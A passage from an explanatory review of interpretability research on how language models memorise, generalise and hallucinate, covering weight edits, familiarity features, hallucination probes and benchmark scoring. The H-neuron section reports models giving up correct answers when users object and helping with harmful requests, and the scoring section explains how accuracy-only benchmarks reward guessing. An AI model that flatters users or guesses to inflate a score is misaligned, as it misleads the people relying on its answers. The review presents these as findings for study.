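The TriviaQA quiz has an open-book version, with a relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt, and a closed-book version without the page. After the edit, the model's score fell from 76% to 72% on the open-book version and from 78% to 65% on the closed-book version. The edit therefore harmed the model's recall of facts more than its ability to find them in a text.

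The edit raised the model's average loss on ordinary text by about 0.18, so the model gave the correct next token about 17% less probability on a typical prediction.

### Why did the sheep go missing?

Arithmetic doesn't fit a simple division between memory and reasoning. In one test problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models wrote the same steps, finding 80 sheep in Charleston and 160 in Toulouse and setting up the total as 20 + 80 + 160. The original model then answered 260, and the edited model answered 220.

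Merullo and colleagues chose this example, and the two models' solutions to other problems often differed more. But the models' test scores follow the same pattern. Accuracy on multi-step arithmetic fell from 29% to 12%, while accuracy on true-or-false logic expressions rose from 76% to 81%. In a test of academic subjects, the mathematics score fell from 23% to 16% and the computer science score stayed at 26%.

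People would call a correct answer to 482317 + 269458 generalisation, yet the edit damaged arithmetic more than any other ability except recitation. The researchers suggest that the model may have memorised many small sums, or that exact calculation may need specialised directions that other text seldom uses. If the second explanation is right, the model could have a rule for adding, like the rotation circuit, that looks flat on average only because most text contains no sums. The edit can't distinguish these explanations because it selects directions by how widely the model uses them, not by what they do.

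The results could also mean that the edit divides tasks by whether they rely on the prompt or the weights, rather than by whether they need reasoning or memory. The abilities that survived rely mostly on information in the prompt, since logic puzzles state their premises and open-book questions come with a source. Reciting a passage, recalling a fact and adding two numbers all rely on something the model learned in training.

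Merullo and colleagues also tested an older method, BalancedSubnet, which trains a model to forget a list of passages. It reduced exact recitation of similar passages to 6%, and the model kept about 90% of its score on word problems like the one about sheep, compared with 66% after the curvature edit. So it's possible to suppress recitation with less damage to arithmetic. However, BalancedSubnet left 60% of the famous quotations intact, and it often made the model repeat the word "measure" when given a memorised passage. The training may have taught the model to break off its recitation without removing the stored passages.

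### Memorised errors built on correct answers

*Reason to Rote* tested whether a network that has memorised a wrong sum still calculates the right one, which would be unnecessary if storage and calculation were always separate. The test used small transformers trained on four-digit addition, with 5% of the training answers wrong in every digit. For example, the answer to 3012 + 2473 was given as 7143 instead of 5485.

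The model first learned to add, and even gave the correct answers to problems whose training answers were wrong. It memorised the wrong answers only later. After memorising them, it apparently still worked out the correct sum and then overrode it. The researchers converted the hidden states at earlier layers into predictions, as the model normally does only at the end. One layer before the end, the first digit of the correct sum was the top prediction for about half of the memorised errors, and the memorised digit was the top prediction for about a tenth. At the final layer, the memorised digit was the top prediction almost every time.

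A second task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer correctly, the model has to work out that Adam's mentor is Drew and then recall whom Drew likes. When the researchers removed information about Drew from the hidden states, the model became less likely to give a memorised wrong answer, even though it could have linked that answer directly to the question without using Drew. This is causal evidence that memorisation used an intermediate step of the reasoning, and it agrees with the finding that the circuits for correct answers appeared to lie inside those for memorised errors.

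In the addition model, the researchers traced some errors to small changes in single neurons. One neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The model had memorised 3536 + 4028 = 6108, although the correct sum is 7564. The neuron's activity had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18 on this problem alone, which helped produce the wrong answer. When the researchers restored the neurons' activity to what it was before memorisation, most of the memorised errors disappeared and the model could still add.

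These results seem to conflict with the two groups of neurons that Doshi and colleagues found. The difference may come from the design of the networks. Doshi and colleagues' network had only one hidden layer, so its neurons worked in parallel and couldn't adjust a finished sum, while a transformer with several layers can calculate an answer early and change it later. The share of wrong answers in the training data also differed, at 35% in one study and 5% in the other, and errors may be easier to add to an existing circuit when they are rare. In either case, memorising an error differs from reciting a poem, because a poem has no correct answer for the model to override.

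### Guessing and recalling a passage

Recitation may involve more than one mechanism. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth and colleagues sorted passages memorised by the Pythia models into frequent, predictable and rare ones. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested whether these categories match differences in attention. For each passage, they recorded how strongly each token attended to each earlier one. This gives a grid of numbers, like an image, and they trained image classifiers to identify each passage's category from its grid.

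The classifiers often confused the older categories. They scored 64.7% on the hardest one, using a measure that counts both false alarms and misses. The researchers compared 54 ways of sorting the passages, and the best had three categories: passages the model hadn't memorised, passages it could guess and passages it had to recall. The score on the hardest category was then 89.0%. Fewer categories make the task easier, but this version was still clearly the best after the researchers adjusted for chance.

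A guessed passage is one whose opening largely determines the rest, through repetition or a fixed template. The classifiers recognised guessed passages mainly from attention in the lower layers, where later tokens attended to matching earlier ones, and recalled passages mainly from attention in the upper layers, where each token attended to the few before it. The number of copies in the training data didn't produce a distinct pattern, and Dentan and colleagues suspect that many supposedly rare passages have near-copies elsewhere.

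This evidence is correlational, because the researchers didn't switch off any part of the network. A repetitive text would probably produce repetitive attention even in a model that had never seen it, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise kinds of text. The researchers also looked only at attention, whereas Merullo and colleagues edited only feed-forward layers.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, found that training affects frequent and rare passages differently. They estimated how each training step changes a Pythia model's loss on a given passage. For passages with more than five copies, training on other text kept weakening the model's memory of them, so it needed the repetition. For rarer memorised passages, training on other text had little effect on average. The two studies are compatible,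 since a model could retrieve both kinds of passage in the same way but forget them at different rates.

Eichin and colleagues also set very few influential weights to zero, mostly in attention layers. The model then recited almost none of the memorised passages, while its loss on other text rose by less than 0.1. In models with up to a billion weights, changing a single attention head was enough. But they chose the weights using the same passages they tested the model on, and they don't know how the change affects other abilities.

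The studies disagree about where memorisation happens. Eichin and colleagues point to the lower layers, Merullo and colleagues edited late ones, and Dentan and colleagues connect guessing with lower layers and recall with upper ones. Differences in models and methods may explain some of the disagreement. Recitation may also need many parts working in sequence, in which case disrupting any one of them would stop it, even if the memorised text isn't stored there.

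### Is there damage in the other direction?

Most of these experiments damage memory and spare something else, so recitation may simply be more fragile than the other abilities. Exact recitation is demanding because every token must be right. If an edited model had a 93% chance of getting each token right, it would complete all 48 only about 3% of the time. The curvature edit caused more than occasional errors, as the edited model's continuations differed from the originals in about 70% of their tokens on average. But one early error can change the rest of a passage, so this figure may exaggerate the damage to what the model had stored.

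Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, tried to show that recall and reasoning can be damaged separately in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Disabling the parts they associated with recall reduced performance on recall by 15% and on reasoning by 2%. Disabling the parts they associated with reasoning reduced recall by 3% and reasoning by 14%. Disabling random parts reduced each by 2%.

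This is the right kind of result, but the evidence is weak. There were only 30 questions of each kind, so the main effects amount to four or five questions each. The abstract describes a consistent pattern across three families of models, but the experiments used one model. The researchers also place reasoning in the later layers, but only layers 1, 2 and 18 out of 28 consistently favoured it. Some of the reasoning questions were also very easy. One states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in.

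| Study | Did damage hit memory and spare the rule or reasoning? | Did other damage do the reverse? |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Merullo and colleagues | Yes for logic, no for arithmetic | None reported |
| *Reason to Rote* | Yes | Partly |
| Eichin and colleagues | Yes, judged by loss on other text | None reported |
| Fartale and colleagues | Yes, on 60 questions | Yes, on 60 questions |

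The "partly" refers to attention heads in the four-digit addition model. Switching off two heads that read the thousands digits badly damaged correct addition and disrupted memorised errors less. Switching off two heads that read the hundreds digits disrupted memorised errors but affected correct addition only mildly. Correct addition and memorised errors may not use separate machinery, though, because the researchers measured the first digit of each answer. The correct first digit depends on the hundreds digits only when there is a carry, while a memorised answer could depend on any digit that helps to identify the problem.

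Comparisons between separately trained models can look like double dissociations too. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) found that a tiny transformer solved single-digit sums left out of its training data, but an equally small one couldn't learn 50 capital cities. Larger models learned all the capitals but failed on the missing sums. This shows that size affects what a network learns, but not that one network keeps sums and capitals in different parts. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) changed the training objective to make models memorise more, and accuracy on unseen examples stayed stable. One kind of performance can therefore change without the other, but the result doesn't show which parts of the network produce either.

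### Does a scale count as separate mechanisms?

Merullo and colleagues describe their results as a spectrum from recitation to logical reasoning. The spectrum has no obvious gap separating one mechanism from another, and the 60% cut-off was a practical choice. By contrast, the neurons in the toy network of Doshi and colleagues formed two clusters, as one would expect from two mechanisms.

Results for common and rare facts give a reason not to read the spectrum as a list of mechanisms. After the curvature edit, the model lost 78% of its original accuracy on the chief executives of companies, which the researchers treat as rarely mentioned facts, while its accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed. Both tasks require the model to recall a fact about a named thing, and nothing suggests that it uses a different method for each. A task's position on the spectrum shows how widely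 the model shares the directions it uses for that task, rather than which method it uses.

Memorisation and generalisation could lie on a single scale and still use different methods at its two ends. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, argue that the boundary between the two is gradual. They trained small transformers on an invented language with 2 million possible sentences. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly, but no particular sentence, needs 20.93 bits to specify any sentence. A model that needs fewer bits for a training sentence must have learned something about that sentence. Early in training, the number of bits fell towards 20.93 for both training sentences and new ones. Later, the larger models needed fewer and fewer bits for training sentences and more for new ones.

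Memorisation took over gradually, but a gradual change in a network's behaviour doesn't show that its methods blend into each other. The rotation circuit that Nanda and colleagues found also formed over thousands of passes, and it is still completely different from a table of stored answers. The order of learning doesn't identify the mechanisms either. Memorisation came first in the grokking experiments, generalisation came first in the invented language and in four-digit addition, and the two developed roughly together in the Pythia models.

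Developers can also build this separation into a network. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes Memorization Sinks, a method that gives each training sequence its own set of neurons to hold memorised content, which makes that content easier to remove later. This doesn't show that ordinary training produces the same separation.

Late in 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reported that individual neurons rarely mix unrelated concepts. This finding doesn't settle whether memorisation and reasoning use different neurons. In the addition model, the neuron that responded to sums in certain ranges had one clear function, yet the model used it both to add correctly and to store an error.

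## Whether networks compute false answers differently from true ones

If a network computed false answers differently from true ones, researchers could detect hallucinations from its activity without looking anything up. Detectors of this kind often work, but models make many of their factual errors on obscure subjects, so a detector could also succeed by measuring how familiar the subject is. Its success therefore doesn't establish that language models "know what they don't know", as some people conclude. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to look at errors about familiar subjects.

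### Probes on true and false statements

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's hidden states as it processed them. They tested each probe on a topic left out of its training data, such as cities or chemical elements. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues repeated the experiment and got almost the same results. With Meta's open model Llama 2 7B, probes on the best layer were right about 83% of the time.

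Many of the false statements, such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34", were implausible because a program had filled in the details at random. Servedio and colleagues replaced them with false statements to which the model assigned about the same probability as the true ones. Accuracy fell to 74%, or 77% when they also trained the probes on the new statements.

They then tested probes on the model's own answers to trivia questions, choosing questions it got right in about five of ten attempts. Even on the best layer, the probes averaged only 59%. This is a hard test, since the model had no settled answer to these questions. But every question produced both true and false answers, so a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising unfamiliar subjects.

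### Recognising a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for familiarity directly. They asked Gemma 2, an open model from Google, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. To find features in the hidden states they used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once. They scored each feature by

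s = share of known subjects that activate it − share of unknown subjects that activate it

A feature active for 80% of known subjects and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75. The most general features distinguished known from unknown subjects of all four kinds and were in the middle layers. One was active for Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine". Another was active for unknown subjects, including "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

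To see whether these features affect answers, the researchers added a feature's direction d to the hidden state x with strength α:

x_new = x + αd

Boosting the unknown-entity feature made the smallest chat model decline almost every test question about unknown subjects, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Boosting the known-entity feature led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss, but reduced abstention only slightly overall. The boosts were large, about twice the size of the hidden state, and the effects were weaker in larger models.

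Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, which had not yet learned to decline questions through post-training. Post-training therefore seems to have linked an existing signal of familiarity to whether the model declines to answer.

Anthropic's researchers traced a similar circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the Dallas and Austin experiment. When they used it as a base model, it continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". As an assistant, it replied that it couldn't find a sports figure of that name. The circuit works roughly as follows:

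1. Any question to the assistant activates "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default.
2. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates known-entity features.
3. The known-entity features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers.

When the researchers activated the known-entity features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. The account is incomplete, though. Activating features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

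The circuit can also misfire without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the known-entity features, even though the model couldn't reliably name one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by a less famous researcher.

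So the circuit responds to whether a name is familiar, which is only indirect evidence that the model has the fact. If the training text mentioned Odile Varnham's concerts hundreds of times but never her birthday, a model with this circuit might recognise her name and then invent a date. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* describes a related case in which Gemma placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when asked in Arabic, and boosting or suppressing the familiarity features still affected its answers.

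Known-entity features come close to being separate components that control abstention, but they aren't fully separate from recall. Ferrando and colleagues found that the unknown-entity feature, besides affecting whether the model answers, reduced attention to the name in the heads that normally retrieve facts about it.

They also found a feature that predicted errors when a chat model did answer, with an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen false answer higher than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In ordinary text, the feature was active in sentences about unknown or undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

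### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that signals like these show whether a model is recalling something, and not whether its answer is true. They start from an account of factual recall by Geva and colleagues, which has three steps. For the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", they are:

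1. Early layers add information about Obama to the hidden states at his name.
2. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts the next token.
3. Upper layers extract the relevant detail, and the model produces "Honolulu".

The same steps can produce a false answer. Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model could use that association to answer correctly that he taught law in Chicago, or incorrectly that he was born there. Cheang and colleagues call the false answer an associated hallucination. (Their illustration says Obama studied in Chicago, but he studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.) If a model has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston and gives her birthplace as "Portland", that is an unassociated hallucination. The invented birthday for Varnham would normally be one too.

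Obama and Chicago only illustrate the idea. The experiment used 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, and the model always took the most probable token. To classify each false answer, the researchers blocked attention from the last position to the person's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which builds on the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

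JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q)/2

P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking. The result is zero if blocking changes nothing, and 1 bit if P and Q have no possible tokens in common. A false answer counted as associated if its divergence was higher than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

LLaMA-3-8B answered 3,506 questions correctly. Of its 8,787 false answers, 1,406 were associated and 7,381 unassociated. The split was closely related to popularity, which the researchers estimated from visits to Wikipedia pages. For the least popular people, 94% of all answers were unassociated hallucinations and only 1% were associated ones. For the most popular, 34% were unassociated hallucinations, 14% were associated ones and 52% were correct.

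Associated hallucinations are therefore the errors about familiar subjects that can separate the two explanations. The researchers tried several detectors, first on a mixture of correct answers and associated hallucinations, and then on a mixture of correct answers and unassociated ones. These are the AUROC scores for LLaMA:

| What the detector used | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
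| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Every method detected unassociated hallucinations well and associated ones poorly. Page views, in the last row, detected unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the probes did, even though they require no access to the network. Much of the apparent success of methods that look inside the network could come from information about how famous the person is.

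Training the model to abstain gave similar results. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned it to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had produced unassociated hallucinations but only 28% of those that had produced associated ones, about the same as the 29.5% it declined of those it had previously answered correctly. So the training taught it to decline questions about unfamiliar people, but not to distinguish associated errors from correct answers. After training on associated hallucinations instead, the model declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

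### Does the labelling guarantee the result?

This comparison risks being circular, because Cheang and colleagues labelled false answers as associated when the answers depended heavily on attention to the name. Their cut-off even ensures that each associated hallucination depends on this attention more than the average correct answer does. They acknowledge that the labelling makes it expected that attention to the name matters for these hallucinations.

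The researchers offer two other tests as independent checks, in which they corrupted the hidden states at the name and, separately, at the last position. Both changes strongly affected correct answers and associated hallucinations, but had less effect on unassociated hallucinations. The first check is not fully independent of the labels, because information about the person reaches the last position mainly through the attention that the researchers had already blocked to assign them.

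The probes are better evidence. Cheang and colleagues trained them on correct answers and associated hallucinations, so the probes could use any difference between the two in the hidden states. The labelling did not hide a signal of truth, but the best probe still reached only 0.69. That is better than chance, so the two kinds of answer are not quite identical inside the network, and a more powerful probe might find a difference that these simple ones missed.

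The experiment is weaker evidence that unassociated hallucinations have a separate mechanism. The cut-off divides a continuous scale, and in the middle layers the hidden states at the names were only about 5% smaller for unassociated hallucinations than for correct answers. The network may run the same three steps for every name. If it has learned almost nothing about Brenda Johnston, the steps retrieve very little, and the rest of the prompt determines the answer. This would explain why the model spread its probability over many answers in such cases, and why hidden states at the last position were more alike across unassociated hallucinations than across correct answers.

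### Neurons that predict hallucinations

Other researchers have looked for hallucination in individual neurons of the feed-forward layers. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, asked six models trivia questions ten times each. For each model they kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer while the model produced the answer:

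contribution of neuron j = ‖output from j alone‖ / ‖output of the whole layer‖

Here ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The researchers trained a classifier to predict hallucinations from these contributions, with a penalty that pushed the weights of most neurons to zero. They call the neurons that kept positive weights H-neurons. Fewer than 1 in 2,000 neurons in every model were H-neurons.

On new trivia questions, the H-neuron classifiers were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. The H-neuron classifiers also worked on questions about invented things, such as who makes a medicine called "volor pri octacap", for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. On that model, the H-neuron classifier was right 43% of the time and the random-neuron classifier 51%.

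Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3 to find out what the neurons do. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises (such as that cats have feathers), follow misleading text in the prompt, give up correct answers when a user objected, and help with harmful requests. In some tests, however, compliance fell at intermediate or high factors.

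Gao and colleagues conclude that H-neurons promote over-compliance, the tendency to give users what they ask for even when the response is false or unsafe. On this account, inventing a birthday has the same cause as abandoning a correct answer under pressure. The classifiers also predicted hallucinations in the base models, so the neurons probably formed during pretraining. Base models aren't trained to please users, so the neurons may have had a simpler role at first, such as favouring a specific continuation over a vague one.

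Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, selected hallucination neurons separately for six fields, including law, science and computer code, and set their activity to zero in three models. The share of wrong answers within each field rose by only about 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Tripling the neurons' activity changed error rates by less than half a percentage point.

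This isn't an exact replication. Vaddi and Vaddi multiplied each neuron's activity by the size of its output weights, without dividing by the output of the whole layer, so they may have selected different neurons. They also counted every wrong answer on a benchmark as a hallucination, including mistakes in classifying the tone of financial news. If silencing the neurons had made a model say "I don't know" instead of guessing, Vaddi and Vaddi would presumably still have counted the answer as wrong. The neurons could therefore affect compliance, as Gao and colleagues found, without affecting accuracy.

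Still, the null result is evidence against the idea that a few neurons cause most false answers. H-neurons may predict errors because they respond to conditions in which errors are common, while many other components produce the errors.

Vaddi and Vaddi also tested whether a classifier trained in one field works in others. The average AUROC was 0.78 in the same field and 0.56 in a different one. They take this to mean that hallucination involves different neurons in different fields. But the benchmarks also differ in the form of their answers. A classifier trained where a model's wrong answers are mostly "yes" could learn to detect "yes", and would then do worse than chance where the wrong answers are mostly "no". Something like this may explain why a classifier trained on code scored 0.21 on moral questions. The poor transfer is good evidence against a universal detector, but weaker evidence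 for separate mechanisms.

### Correct answers that the model doesn't give

Some false answers concern facts that a model gets right when asked differently. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) examines such cases in Llama 2. The model completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics". But when given "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it wrote that the answer was unclear from the biographical information. Jiang and colleagues count this as a hallucination, though it is closer to abstention. Other failures in their data were wrong names and irrelevant text.

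Researchers converted the hidden state at each layer into a prediction to follow the correct answer through the network. At the most favourable layer, the correct answer ranked first in 78% of successful attempts but 31% of failed ones. In most failures, the network apparently hadn't retrieved the answer, but in some, the answer appeared partway through and later layers suppressed it.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examined more closely how a network can contain evidence for the right answer and still give a wrong one. They asked eight open models 500 factual questions each, and later repeated the tests on five more. They compared each correct answer with up to eight wrong answers of the same kind, such as other cities. They called the correct answer readable if its first token scored higher than all the wrong answers somewhere in the middle or later layers. With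 eight wrong answers, the correct one would come first by chance about 11% of the time.

When the researchers converted hidden states directly into predictions, they could read the correct answer in 23% to 42% of the eight models' failures. A trained probe found it in 27% to 31%, and a control probe trained on random labels found it in 10% to 15%. The methods often disagreed about which answers were readable, and all three methods they tried agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures. Readability therefore shows that a particular method can extract evidence for an answer, not that the model "knows" it.

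Whether the correct token comes out on top depends on a margin:

margin = logit of the correct token − logit of its strongest rival

If "Leeds" has a logit of 12.1 and "London" 12.6, the margin is −0.5 and "London" wins. Ruscio and Thompson found that the models' average preferences, which ignore the particular question, favoured the wrong token in 67% to 82% of failures. Common words tend to start with an advantage. But removing the part of the hidden state associated with word frequency made the correct token win in only 2% to 5% of failures, so this advantage alone explains few of the errors.

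They also raised the support for the correct token to the level typical of each model's successes. The model then chose that token in 83% to 92% of failures. This can't be used as a remedy, because someone has to know the answer first, and the same edit could presumably promote a wrong token. It also often corrected only the start of the answer. The whole answer was right in 31% to 38% of these cases, because the model could begin with the right first name and continue with the wrong surname. Readable answers were no easier to recover than unreadable ones.

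Ruscio and Thompson found questions that a model answered correctly in one prompt format and incorrectly in another. They copied the hidden state from the successful prompt into the failing one, about three-quarters of the way through the network. The model then ranked the correct first token highest in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when they copied the hidden state from a different question. There were only 18 to 45 such pairs per model, but the difference is large. The models had learned these facts, and the prompt format determined whether they retrieved them strongly enough to answer correctly.

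### Recall, familiarity, compliance or truth?

None of these signals can detect truth perfectly, because a lucky guess can come from the same activity in the network as an unlucky one. They can still show that the model is guessing, which is useful.

Associated hallucinations pose the opposite problem, because the model recalls something about a familiar subject and is still wrong. Detectors did poorly on these errors, and so did probes when Servedio and colleagues compared true and false answers to the same questions. Known-entity features seem to track familiarity, the detectors tested by Cheang and colleagues mostly track recall, and H-neurons may track compliance. All three correlate with truth because models are more often right about things they have learned, and more often wrong when they answer regardless of whether they know. If these networks also represent truth itself, the signal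 is weak or hard to extract. Most of the models tested had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so larger models may differ.

False answers also appear to arise in several ways. An invented birthday is a guess made when the model recalls almost nothing. The false answer that Obama was born in Chicago would come from recalling a real but misleading association, much like the inference that Raul codes in Java. When a model fails on one wording and succeeds on another, it has learned the fact but doesn't retrieve it strongly enough. More than one of these problems can affect a single answer. In the Karpathy example, the familiar name suppressed abstention, and the model then probably chose a paper it associated with his field.

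The one-process view is strongest for associated hallucinations, which seem to rely on the same steps as correct recall. It is weaker for the choice between answering and abstaining, because researchers can change that choice by manipulating familiarity features. But these features also allow the model to answer correctly that Michael Jordan played basketball, so they aren't a mechanism for producing falsehoods. H-neurons are the closest candidate for a mechanism specific to hallucination, but silencing such neurons barely changed how often models were wrong.

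## How the labels change what evaluations measure

Most people who test commercial models can't see inside them, so they label each answer by comparing it with outside records. To call an answer a hallucination, they need to know the truth, or at least name a reference world, as Liu and colleagues recommend. They need the training data to call it memorised, and both to call it generalised, because a generalised answer has to be correct and absent from the training data.

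Most benchmarks score only whether an answer is correct. If a model gives the correct sum of 482317 and 269458, its accuracy rises by the same amount whether it worked out the answer or had seen it before. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking a graduate economics exam, notes that headline accuracy can mix reasoning with recall. "I don't know" and an invented birthday also get the same score, since neither is correct.

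### Why accuracy rewards guessing

A model that guesses Odile Varnham's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining never gives the highest expected score on a question marked only right or wrong, because whatever the model's beliefs, at least one answer has some chance of being correct.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, a response that doesn't help the user may get 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair response containing hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Developers use scores like these to choose training data, methods and models, so the scoring affects how models behave as well as how they rank.

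The usual remedy is to deduct points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and abstaining earns 0. A model with a probability p of being right can expect p − L(1 − p) points from answering. This is more than 0 only if

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L)

The threshold t is 0 when there is no penalty, so the model should always guess. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75% and a penalty of 9 to 90%. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models with prompts that included a penalty of 100, which sets the threshold at 99%.

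The penalty can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 55 | 50 |
| Wrong | 45 | 10 |
| Abstained | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 50% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −80 | 20 |

Suppose also that the models know the same facts, and that A guesses on the 40 questions that B declines. A's guesses add 5 right answers and 35 wrong ones, so each guess had a 1 in 8 chance of being right. At those odds, guessing raises the expected score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than a seventh of a point.

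The right penalty, L, depends on how much harm errors do to people. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. The choice of L therefore depends on the observer's interests, but the number of false answers is the same for every observer.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Examiners usually tell students how they will mark wrong answers, but the prompts in benchmarks that penalise errors have usually not included the penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" questions, which state the scoring rule in the prompt. The model can then guess when there is no penalty for a wrong answer and abstain when the penalty is high.

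They tested this idea with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, on four frontier models of the time. They wanted to know which scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers agree.
3. If they agree, it gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

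The table gives average scores per question, without the method and then with it:

| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
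| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the method lowered for every model. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject a method that prevents many false answers. When the prompt stated the rule, the method improved every score.

The third column tests a slightly different method, though. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so in that column the model chose the better of its two answers instead. The small gains there show that a second attempt can help, but they provide little evidence about abstention.

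Stating the rule didn't make the models cautious enough. Without the method, all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Instructions can also change how often a model is wrong. Given only the questions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini, but it also got 76.7% wrong. Its weights had not changed, so a hallucination rate describes a model under particular instructions. Some of the extra errors may not count as hallucinations, since the prompt had asked for a best guess.

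Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty. A model could follow stated penalties well and still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary conversation.

### What a hallucination rate divides by

Evaluators use "hallucination rate" for several different fractions:

| Measure | What it counts | What it divides by |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on SimpleQA | Wrong answers | All questions |
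| Hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience | Wrong answers | All responses that aren't fully correct, including abstentions |
| Hallucination rate on PhantomBench | Any answer | Questions about things that don't exist |
| Hallucination-when-should-abstain | Any answer | Questions on which the model should abstain |
| False abstention cost | Abstentions | Questions the model has shown it can answer |

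*PhantomBench* (2026) counts every answer about a non-existent thing as a failure, so there is no need to check whether the answer is true. The last two measures come from *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), a study of small models that answer from retrieved documents. If the documents are misleading, any answer counts as a failure, even a correct one. This measure treats a lucky guess as a hallucination, which fits the definitions based on a model's grounds for an answer rather than the answer's truth.

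AA-Omniscience, from the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, gives the most useful recent comparison of leading models. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1.

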